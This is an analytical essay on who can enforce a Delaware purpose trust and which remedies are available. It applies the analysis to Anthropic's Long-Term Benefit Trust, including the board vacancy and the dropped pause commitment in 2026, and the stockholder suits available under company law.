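| Ignored the share for five years and did not care what happened to the paper | Probably liable, since Millett treated reckless indifference as a form of dishonesty | Liable | Probably excused |
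| Took a bribe to keep the party's directors | Liable | Liable | Liable |

These clauses mainly protect trustees from having to pay. A trustee who neglected the share has still committed a breach, so a court can order him to vote it or can remove him. A clause that reduces the duty itself limits the enforcer more. If a Delaware document provides that the trustees "may, but need not" vote, a trustee who ignores every meeting has arguably committed no breach for the enforcer to take to court.

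### Time limits

Under section 1005 of the UTC, a beneficiary has one year to sue after the trustee sends a report that adequately discloses a possible claim and explains the time limit. A report is adequate if it contains enough information that the beneficiary knows of the possible claim or should have asked about it. Without such a report, the limit is five years after the trustee leaves office, the beneficiary's interest ends, or the trust ends, whichever comes first. If the newspaper trustees stay in office and never send a proper report, the enforcer may still be able to sue over meetings the trustees missed a decade ago.

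Trustees therefore have a reason to be candid. Suppose they write to a Delaware enforcer on 1 March 2030, "We did not vote at the 2027, 2028 or 2029 meetings." Delaware law presumes that she received the letter seven days later, so her year to sue would normally end on 8 March 2031, even if the letter doesn't mention the deadline or she never reads it. If the letter also announces that a trustee is resigning and explains the shorter limit for that case, she has only 120 days to sue him, until 6 July 2030, provided he hands over the trust property within a reasonable time.

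In Colorado's version, published in Public.Law's *Limitation of actions against trustee*, the one-year limit does not prevent a claim for fraud or misrepresentation related to the report. For example, trustees who write "we voted at every meeting" when they never did cannot count on the limit.

It is not entirely clear how these time limits apply to enforcers. The UTC's limit applies to "a beneficiary", and although an enforcer has a qualified beneficiary's rights, the code does not expressly apply a beneficiary's deadlines to her. Delaware's limit covers any "person", but it is less clear whether a year that ran out under one enforcer also bars her successor. The Delaware statute lets a founder reduce this risk by extending the period in the trust document. Three years would give a new enforcer time to read her predecessor's files.

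### Settling or giving up a claim

An enforcer may have good reasons to settle. If the newspaper trustees admit their neglect, agree to resign and promise to hand over their records, a trial would achieve little more. But the claim the enforcer gives up may be the only one that anyone can bring on behalf of the trust's purpose.

In Delaware, an enforcer can easily give up her claim against a trustee. A person who consented to a breach, or later released the trustee from liability, cannot hold him liable for it, even if he gave nothing in return. An enforcer can also give up whatever time remains under the one-year limit. A release fails if the trustee obtained it by improper conduct, or if the person who signed it did not know her rights or the important facts. An enforcer might therefore be able to withdraw a release she signed before seeing the voting records, but probably not one she signed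 afterwards.

The enforcer can also settle the question of the trustees' liability out of court if everyone whose interest the agreement affects takes part. The agreement normally cannot violate a material purpose of the trust, but this limit does not apply if the settlor joins the agreement. For example, if the newspaper founder changed her mind about the party donor, she could join the trustees and a tired enforcer in a settlement that weakens the trust's purpose.

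The enforcer has some duty to resist a bad settlement with the trustees. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, she is a fiduciary when she enforces the trust, unless the trust document provides otherwise, and the statute on trustees' liability now covers enforcers too. If she took a payment for herself in return for releasing the trustees, she might have to hand it over, but only if somebody found out and sued her. A founder can make a bad settlement harder by requiring a judge's approval for any release of the trustees, with notice to an outside charity. The founder should let small claims settle without a judge, because the approval hearing could cost more than the dispute.

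### What a court can order

The UTC and Delaware law give judges similar, flexible lists of remedies. Judges can act against a breach that "may occur" as well as one that has happened, which matters because some of the worst harm to a purpose is hard to undo.

The judge can order the trustees to vote the share at the next meeting. She will be reluctant to choose the directors herself, but she can require the trustees to consider the candidates honestly and ignore their friendship with the donor.

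The judge can grant an **injunction** forbidding a sale of the share. The enforcer will usually have to act within days and show that waiting for a trial would cause harm that money cannot repair. The permanent loss of a newspaper's independence is a strong example.

The judge can suspend the trustees and appoint a special fiduciary, who could vote the share in their place while the case continues. Permanent removal is often the best remedy for idleness, because an order to vote does little to make an uninterested trustee more diligent. In Delaware, section 3327 lets one officeholder ask the Court of Chancery to remove another, and the code counts enforcers as officeholders. The grounds include breach of trust, unwillingness to do the job, and hostility between officeholders that threatens the trust's efficient administration. Because of this last ground, trustees may answer an enforcer's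 lawsuit with a petition to remove her.

**Setting a decision aside.** The judge can cancel the sale of the share unless the buyer paid for it in good faith, without knowing that the trustees were misusing their power. This exception probably protects a stranger who paid a fair price, even if he didn't investigate the trustees' authority before buying, but not a party donor who bribed a trustee. Cancelling an old vote is difficult in practice because the directors will have since hired people, signed contracts and published newspapers, so it is more realistic to replace them at the next meeting.

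Under section 1002 of the Uniform Trust Code, a trustee who commits a breach owes either the amount needed to restore the trust to the value it would otherwise have had or the profit he made from the breach, whichever is greater. Delaware also lets a beneficiary claim "such other amount as may be determined by the court". An enforcer could argue that this covers a breach with no financial loss, but a judge would have little guidance in putting a dollar value on independence. The judge can also reduce or refuse the trustees' pay. Courts traditionally did not award punitive damages for breach of trust, so enforcers cannot rely on them instead. A Kansas drafting committee proposed allowing punitive damages in its version of the code, along with double damages for embezzlement.

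### An illustrative lawsuit over a share with no economic rights

Suppose a trust holds one share that elects most of a company's board. The share pays no dividend and would bring in nothing if the company were sold or closed. The trust also has $500,000 in cash for expenses, and its trustees receive a total of $40,000 a year. They ignore the share for five years while the directors abandon the purpose. A full trial would cost the enforcer $2 million.

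She can prove the breach, but the trust has lost almost no money. The share had no financial value before or after the neglect, and the trustees made no secret profit. If the judge makes them return all their pay, the trust gets back $200,000, a tenth of the cost of the case.

A second trust holds ordinary shares in a similar company and should receive dividends of $5 million a year. Its trustees are just as idle, and the managers award themselves bonuses that cut the dividends to $2 million a year for five years, so the trust loses $15 million.

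| | Trust with one control share | Trust that receives dividends |
|---|---|---|
| Financial loss over five years | $0 | $15 million |
| Trustees' pay that a court could recover | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Enforcer's legal costs | $2 million | $2 million |
| Best financial result | A loss of $1.8 million | A gain of $13.2 million |

The second result assumes that no clause excuses the trustees from liability and that they or their insurers can pay. Even so, a lawyer might take the second case for a share of any compensation, but none would take the first on those terms. Company managers and trustees can make the same calculation, so trustees of a control share have little reason to fear a claim for compensation.

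Dividends don't make the purpose easier to value. If the second company abandoned its purpose but kept paying $5 million a year, the trust would have no financial loss either, but it could pay for the $2 million case with less than six months' income.

### Paying for a claim over a control share

An enforcer of a control trust should normally spend her money on getting the records, stopping a sale, making the trustees vote and removing them if they won't. These remedies protect the purpose directly and do not require her to prove a financial loss. They can also be cheaper. If a removal petition based only on the trustees' attendance record cost $150,000, the $500,000 in the example would cover it. A claim for compensation is worth adding if a trustee took a bribe or sold the share cheaply, but it is seldom a good reason to go to trial.

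An enforcer who sues over simple neglect cannot count on recovering her costs from the trustees. According to comments by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, courts traditionally made one side pay the other's costs only for egregious conduct, such as fraud or bad faith. If the case benefited the trust, the judge can charge her costs to the trust instead. In the example, the trust would have at most $700,000 after the trustees repaid their fees, so somebody else would have to pay at least $1.3 million of the cost of a full trial.

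Money the company deposits with an independent agent at the start would be much safer than its promise to pay later. A press-freedom charity might help fund a case about a newspaper, but a founder cannot count on a donation decades ahead.

The trustees may spend the fund on their own lawyers before the enforcer can use it, and in Delaware the judge may order repayment only after finding a breach. The founder could change that rule in the trust document by requiring the trustees to release a dollar to the enforcer for every dollar of trust money they spend on their own defence, so that $500,000 in cash would give each side $250,000.

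## Testing Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a Delaware purpose trust that owns one share in Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models. The share lets the trustees elect most of the board. If they neglect that job, the company can sue them, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Both have more to lose from strict trustees than from idle ones. In 2026, the trustees left a board seat empty for months, and the company withdrew a promise to pause AI development. Each event gave the company and stockholders possible grounds to sue, but a court would probably have found no breach.

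Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, describes the trust's current powers. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Trading began on 19 November, and Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reports the company's value. Anthropic also filed the trust agreement, which had been private since it announced the trust in 2023. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) lists the trust and founder agreements as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2.

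### What the trust controls

The trust has the same purpose as the company. As a public benefit corporation (PBC), Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The trustees must use their powers to make sure it strikes this balance. Stockholders' returns are therefore part of the purpose, so a trustee who disregarded them entirely could commit a breach of trust, as could one who disregarded safety.

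Five trustees decide how to use the share. One of the five places was empty in October 2026, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The other four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms, choose their own successors and have no financial stake in Anthropic. A Delaware trust company serves alongside them as administrative trustee, with narrow powers meant to keep the trust under Delaware's law and courts.

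The trust's share is the only one in its class, Class T. The company has four other classes.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors, with no vote on general matters | None |
| F | A holding company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
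| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total while Class F exists | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | The same as Class A |

Class F lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, but Class T has no expiry date.

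The trust's majority on the board is less firm than the S-1's cover page suggests. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the trustees alone elect three of the seven directors. The other stockholders elect three more, in a vote the founders control. The trustees nominate the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

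Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have independent directors choose its board nominees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board. The company has used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. The trust's control of the board therefore helped a founder gain a say in nominating the director who gives the trust its majority.

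*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They choose directors, give advice and receive advance notice of certain major decisions. They can ask for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, though the company may withhold some, such as customers' confidential data. A court could fault the trustees only for how they used these powers. Because they cannot sell the share, the breach that is easiest to prove, a cheap sale to a friend, should never arise.

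### The enforcement clause

According to Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design the trust, the trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by stockholder groups that meet requirements for the size of their holding and how long they have had it (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

The lawyers gave no figures, and Anthropic has since rewritten its share structure, so a stockholder considering a claim should first check the filed agreement for the required percentage and holding period, and for whether nonvoting stock counts. She should also check whether the clause gives these claimants the exclusive right to sue. Delaware has expressly allowed exclusive rights since 2025, even for older trusts. If the right is not exclusive, one trustee may be able to sue the others, and an outsider with a special interest may be able to ask the Court of Chancery for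 another enforcer.

### Anthropic as plaintiff

Anthropic created the trust and can also enforce it. It has lawyers and money, and it can observe the trustees' work closely. But the trustees can remove at least three of the seven directors who would decide whether to sue, so a director who proposed suing them for inaction might be removed.

The directors whom the founders elect do not depend on the trustees and could try to assemble a majority for a lawsuit. But they have little reason to sue trustees who do nothing, because such trustees leave management alone. If the trustees instead replaced three directors for approving the release of a dangerous model, the founders' directors could argue that the trustees had ignored stockholders' financial interests, which the purpose requires them to weigh, and press the company to sue. Anthropic is therefore a more plausible plaintiff against trustees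 who act than against trustees who do nothing.

If the board refuses to sue, a stockholder might try to bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf. She would normally have to show that at least half of the directors could not judge the matter impartially. Delaware judges have long held that directors don't lose their independence merely because a controlling stockholder elected them. She would need stronger evidence, such as a director's close friendship with a trustee or a payment from one.

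### Stockholders with enough stock

The holding test probably excludes most of the public. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares into its own Public Benefit Fund, which Lichtenberg puts at about 5 per cent of the company, so Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares in all. The buyers in the November sale spent $81.3 billion, just over 5 per cent of the company at a $1.5 trillion valuation. If the trust agreement requires a group to have held 5 per cent for three years, almost all of those buyers would have to join the lawsuit, and they could not bring it before late 2029.

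The seven co-founders have about 240 million shares each. Together they own about 10 per cent and would pass that test. A large business partner might pass it alone if nonvoting stock counts. Amazon, for example, has agreed to cap its stake at 12 per cent, according to Rijo.

Neither the founders nor the business partners are likely to complain that the trustees are too lenient. The founders run the company that the trustees are supposed to watch. Amazon and Google sell Anthropic computing power, and some of the funding they provide depends on how much capacity it takes or how much revenue it earns. If the trustees chose directors who slowed the training of new models, Anthropic would need fewer chips.

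Charities might make better plaintiffs. Rijo reports that two charities own Anthropic stock, although the chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds irrevocable proxies to vote it. A proxy does not ordinarily take away an owner's right to sue, so a charity could join a group of plaintiffs if its agreement with Amodei allowed it. However, protecting the mission may reduce the value of the charity's own stock.

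If Delaware's default rule that enforcers are fiduciaries covers stockholder groups, Amazon could not properly enforce the trust just to sell more computing power. But someone would have to prove that motive, and Amazon could point to the part of the purpose that protects stockholders.

### Trustees, officials and the public

A trustee knows more than any stockholder about whether her colleagues are neglecting their duties. Unless the agreement prevents it, she can ask the Court of Chancery to remove them. But her colleagues vote on whether she serves another year, so they could wait for her term to end and decline to renew it. The administrative trustee might also be able to petition, but it has little to do with choosing directors and may never receive the relevant papers.

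The attorney general probably has no right to sue, because a purpose that includes stockholders' returns is unlikely to count as charitable. Members of the public also cannot sue on the grounds that the trust is meant to benefit them.

An Anthropic safety researcher has a better argument. Her work depends on the company's mission, so she may have the special interest that Delaware requires of someone who asks a court to appoint a new enforcer. But the court appoints one only if nobody is willing and able to serve, and Anthropic, the current enforcer, will be available for as long as it exists. She would have to persuade a judge that a company cannot enforce a trust against the trustees who choose most of its directors, or that the court should remove Anthropic as enforcer. A judge might accept this, but she would risk her job by bringing the case.

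### The board seat left empty in 2026

Jay Kreps, whom the trust had put on Anthropic's board, resigned in May 2026. The trustees had still not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong.

The trust lost its board majority when Kreps left. Before the company went public, the trust filled four of the seven seats, common stockholders filled two and preferred stockholders filled one. The vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and three others (Dario and Daniela Amodei and the investors' choice, Yasmin Razavi). The chief executive breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei would have decided any vote that split along those lines.

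There may never have been such a vote, because directors owe their duties to the company and need not side with whoever elected them. The trust had appointed Narasimhan only in April, so the directors it chose seem to have outnumbered the others for just a few weeks before Kreps resigned.

Anthropic could have sued the trustees for failing to fill the vacant board seat, but the vacancy gave the chief executive a casting vote, which he could have used to block the suit. If he had stood aside because of that conflict, the three directors appointed by the trust would have outnumbered the other two, and they would have had to vote to sue the people who had appointed them. Large stockholders had no obvious reason to want another trust-appointed director just before a share sale. The most likely plaintiff was a trustee who could not get her colleagues to agree on a candidate.

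Whether the trustees breached their duty depends on what they did between May and October. Electing directors is most of their job, and they left a seat empty while the company amended its charter and prepared the largest share sale on record. If their minutes showed no discussion of candidates in those months, a judge could well call it neglect.

The trustees could have defended the delay on several grounds. Anthropic's board took a year to find the first trustees, so five months is not obviously too long to find a director. Kreps may have left because of a conflict of interest, as loops presumes, and many qualified technology executives would have the same problem. The trustees might also have been waiting for the new charter, which gives the nominating committee a say over one of their choices. Under Delaware's default rule, the trust's three remaining directors could have filled the seat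 themselves, unless the charter or bylaws provided otherwise. If the trustees had a record of interviews and a sensible reason for the delay, they would probably have won.

Even a successful plaintiff would have gained little. The trust had lost no money, and the judge would most likely have ordered the trustees to fill the vacant seat by a certain date. The case would have been much stronger if the seat had stayed empty for two years, or if an email had shown that a trustee kept it open as a favour to management.

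### The decision to drop the pause commitment

Anthropic's safety policy used to commit the company to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus, summarizes the company's position on most measures to slow AI development as "across the industry or it's no good".

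The trustees had no veto over this decision. Narasimhan had not yet joined the board, so the trustees had apparently elected at most three of its members. A plaintiff would have had to argue that the trustees failed to use their other powers. They could have demanded the company's reasoning, advised against the change, or replaced the directors they had elected if those directors supported it. Anthropic would hardly have sued its trustees for tolerating its own decision, so the likely plaintiffs were again the large stockholders or a dissenting trustee.

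The plaintiff would have had a good opening argument. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said the trustees could, for example, ensure that the company's leaders had an incentive to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks rather than put being first to market above everything else. A promise to pause limits a company most when pausing would cost it money, so trustees who let such a promise lapse without objecting have arguably failed to act in the kind of situation Anthropic created the trust for.

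The trustees could have replied that pausing alone hands the lead to less careful developers. Anthropic's founders have long believed that the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. Mowshowitz is more sceptical and thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

A judge would have asked whether the trustees considered the change honestly and with enough information, not who was right. The trustees own no Anthropic stock, so they lack the most obvious conflict of interest. They would probably have won unless they had ignored the matter altogether.

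The case would have been easier to judge if the promise had been in the trust's terms and not just in a policy the company could change. Suppose the trust agreement had required the trustees to vote against any director who supported weakening the commitment. The judge could then have compared the old policy with the new one and checked how the trustees voted at the next election.

The trustees also contribute a closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year. An enforcer could compare these commentaries with the trustees' minutes. If the trustees praised the company's caution in public but had never discussed the pause decision, that would be good evidence of neglect.

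### Two other lawsuits under company law

Besides a claim against the trustees, events like these could lead to two other lawsuits under the Delaware General Corporation Law, with different plaintiffs and defendants.

| | Breach of trust | Disputed board seat (section 225) | Balancing duty (section 367) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the court decides | Whether the trustees misused or neglected their powers | Who validly holds the seat | Whether the directors failed to balance profit, the public benefit and the interests of those affected |
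| Who can sue | Anthropic or a qualifying stockholder group, and perhaps a trustee | Any stockholder or director | Stockholders who together own enough stock |
| Who defends | The trustees | The company and anyone else who claims the seat | The directors |
| Likely remedy | An order to act, or removal | A ruling on who is a director | An order about the decision, or compensation for the company |

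Suppose the trustees elect a strict safety researcher to the board, and the company refuses to seat her because the nominating committee did not consent. The trustees can ask the Court of Chancery under section 225 to rule that she is a director. Judges usually hear these cases quickly, because a company cannot run properly while people dispute who is on its board. The judge could decide the case without ruling on whether the appointment was good for humanity, by reading the charter to see whether the researcher had won one of the three seats the trust controls alone or the seventh seat, which needs the committee's consent.

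Section 225 works best once someone has a claim to the seat. It would not have filled the vacancy that Kreps left, because the trustees had chosen nobody. It also may not help if the committee rejects every nominee for the seventh seat. The trustees would then have to argue that the committee's members had violated the charter or breached their duties as directors.

If the trustees are too timid to sue, an enforcer could normally ask a court to make them. Here the enforcer with the most resources is Anthropic, which would have to sue the trustees to force a lawsuit against itself. An ordinary stockholder could avoid this problem because, as section 225 is worded, the owner of a single Class A share could ask the court to confirm the researcher's election. A share cost $83 in the public offering (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

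### How much stock a balancing suit requires

Suppose the directors approve a reckless release and the trustees re-elect them all. Stockholders can sue the directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit, but section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2 per cent of the shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need either 2 per cent or $2 million of stock, whichever is less.

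At a value of $1.5 trillion, 2 per cent of Anthropic is $30 billion, so the threshold is $2 million, which is 15,000 times smaller. Meeting it took 24,097 shares at the offer price of $83, or 17,938 at the opening price of $111.50. The threshold was still $2 million when the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion that day, although 2 per cent was then over $40 billion.

The listing greatly widened the group of possible plaintiffs. Just before the listing, plaintiffs needed 2 per cent, or roughly 340 million shares, so even a co-founder with 240 million would have needed to join with another shareholder. Once trading began, a long-serving employee or a small pension fund could have held enough shares to sue.

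New investors still have a harder time challenging old decisions, because most suits of this kind are derivative, and a derivative plaintiff must have owned stock when the directors made the decision. Someone who first bought Anthropic shares in November could not bring a derivative suit over the pause commitment, but an employee who has owned stock since January could if that stock is now worth at least $2 million.

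She would probably lose. Section 365 protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision about the balance, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Many sensible people think a lone pause would achieve nothing, so the directors should succeed if they discussed the change properly. Directors also owe no duty to members of the public merely because the company's public benefit concerns them.

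A stockholder who thinks Anthropic spends too much on safety can use the same section. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor whom Ortutay interviewed, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to show what the balancing duty changes. An ordinary board could hardly refuse such a high offer, even if it distrusted the buyer. A PBC's board may weigh the harm to the public, but a stockholder who wanted the money could sue it for getting the balance wrong.

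The trust probably cannot bring a balancing suit by itself. It owns one share out of about 17 billion, and a share that nobody can sell has no obvious market value. The trustees would have to sue alongside stockholders who own $2 million of stock. Otherwise, their remedy is to replace directors who neglect the mission, and Gadinis warns that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority".

### The case that the trust is weak and secretive

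Zach Stein-Perlman argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. Anthropic had published too little for anyone to tell how easily they could do so. In his view, the company had not shown that the trustees could do anything the stockholders disliked.

The trust has since filled several board seats, which answers part of the criticism. But appointing directors whom management accepts doesn't test the power that Stein-Perlman doubted. To test it, the trustees would have to remove a director whom the founders wanted to keep, or appoint one whom they opposed. Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1 also supports Stein-Perlman's central point, since the founders and employees together still have enough votes to overrule the trust without proving a breach in court.

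Mowshowitz also objects that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". One of the first trustees, Paul Christiano, had founded the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety. The four trustees in office in October 2026 were best known for work in global health, national security, economics and physics. The S-1 lists AI safety among the expertise trustees should have. An enforcer could ask the trustees to fill the vacant fifth seat with an AI safety specialist, but a judge is unlikely to order this unless the trust agreement requires one.

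When loops wrote in early October, before the S-1, outsiders could not read the trust agreement, so they could not tell who had the right to sue over the empty board seat. A stockholder can now look this up, which weakens the complaint about secrecy. But loops also asked Anthropic to publish a separate voting agreement, which might commit the trust to appointing directors in a particular way. An enforcer would need to see any such contract, because the trustees might defend a bad appointment by saying they had promised to make it.

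The trustees' minutes and their reasons for choosing directors remain private too. Gadinis expects Anthropic to reveal more now that investors can question it in public. Further disclosure should help outsiders judge the company's conduct, but it won't show whether the trustees discussed a vacant seat in July.

### The designers' case for flexibility and few lawsuits

Morley and colleagues call the trust "a kind of modest experiment". Its designers wanted an arrangement that was hard but not impossible to change, because nobody knew how trustees would use power over a company whose technology might become very dangerous. Anthropic gave the same reason in 2023, adding that people rarely get something like this right on the first try. Stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, but the majority they need grows as the company's technology becomes more powerful. Without this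 power, trustees who refused to correct a mistake in the trust agreement could leave the company bound by it for decades.

There is also a good case for limiting who can sue. If anyone could sue on humanity's behalf, a competitor might do so just to read the trustees' papers. A holding period keeps out investors who buy stock just to sue. Few people with no financial stake in Anthropic would agree to be trustees if they could be sued over every board election.

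The designers rely partly on one-year terms to keep trustees diligent, since each has to satisfy the others to stay. Only one of the five original trustees, Shah, was still in office in October 2026. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January, was not among the four trustees that Lichtenberg named. This turnover may mean that trustees judge one another strictly, or only that busy people leave. One-year terms would not ensure diligence if all five trustees were content to do very little, because they could keep re-electing one another.

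These are good reasons to have few plaintiffs, but they don't explain why the designers gave the right to sue only to the company and its investors. The trust agreement could also have named a university or a safety research group as an enforcer. One more plaintiff would not have exposed the trustees to a flood of lawsuits, and the stockholders could have removed it by amendment if it abused its position.
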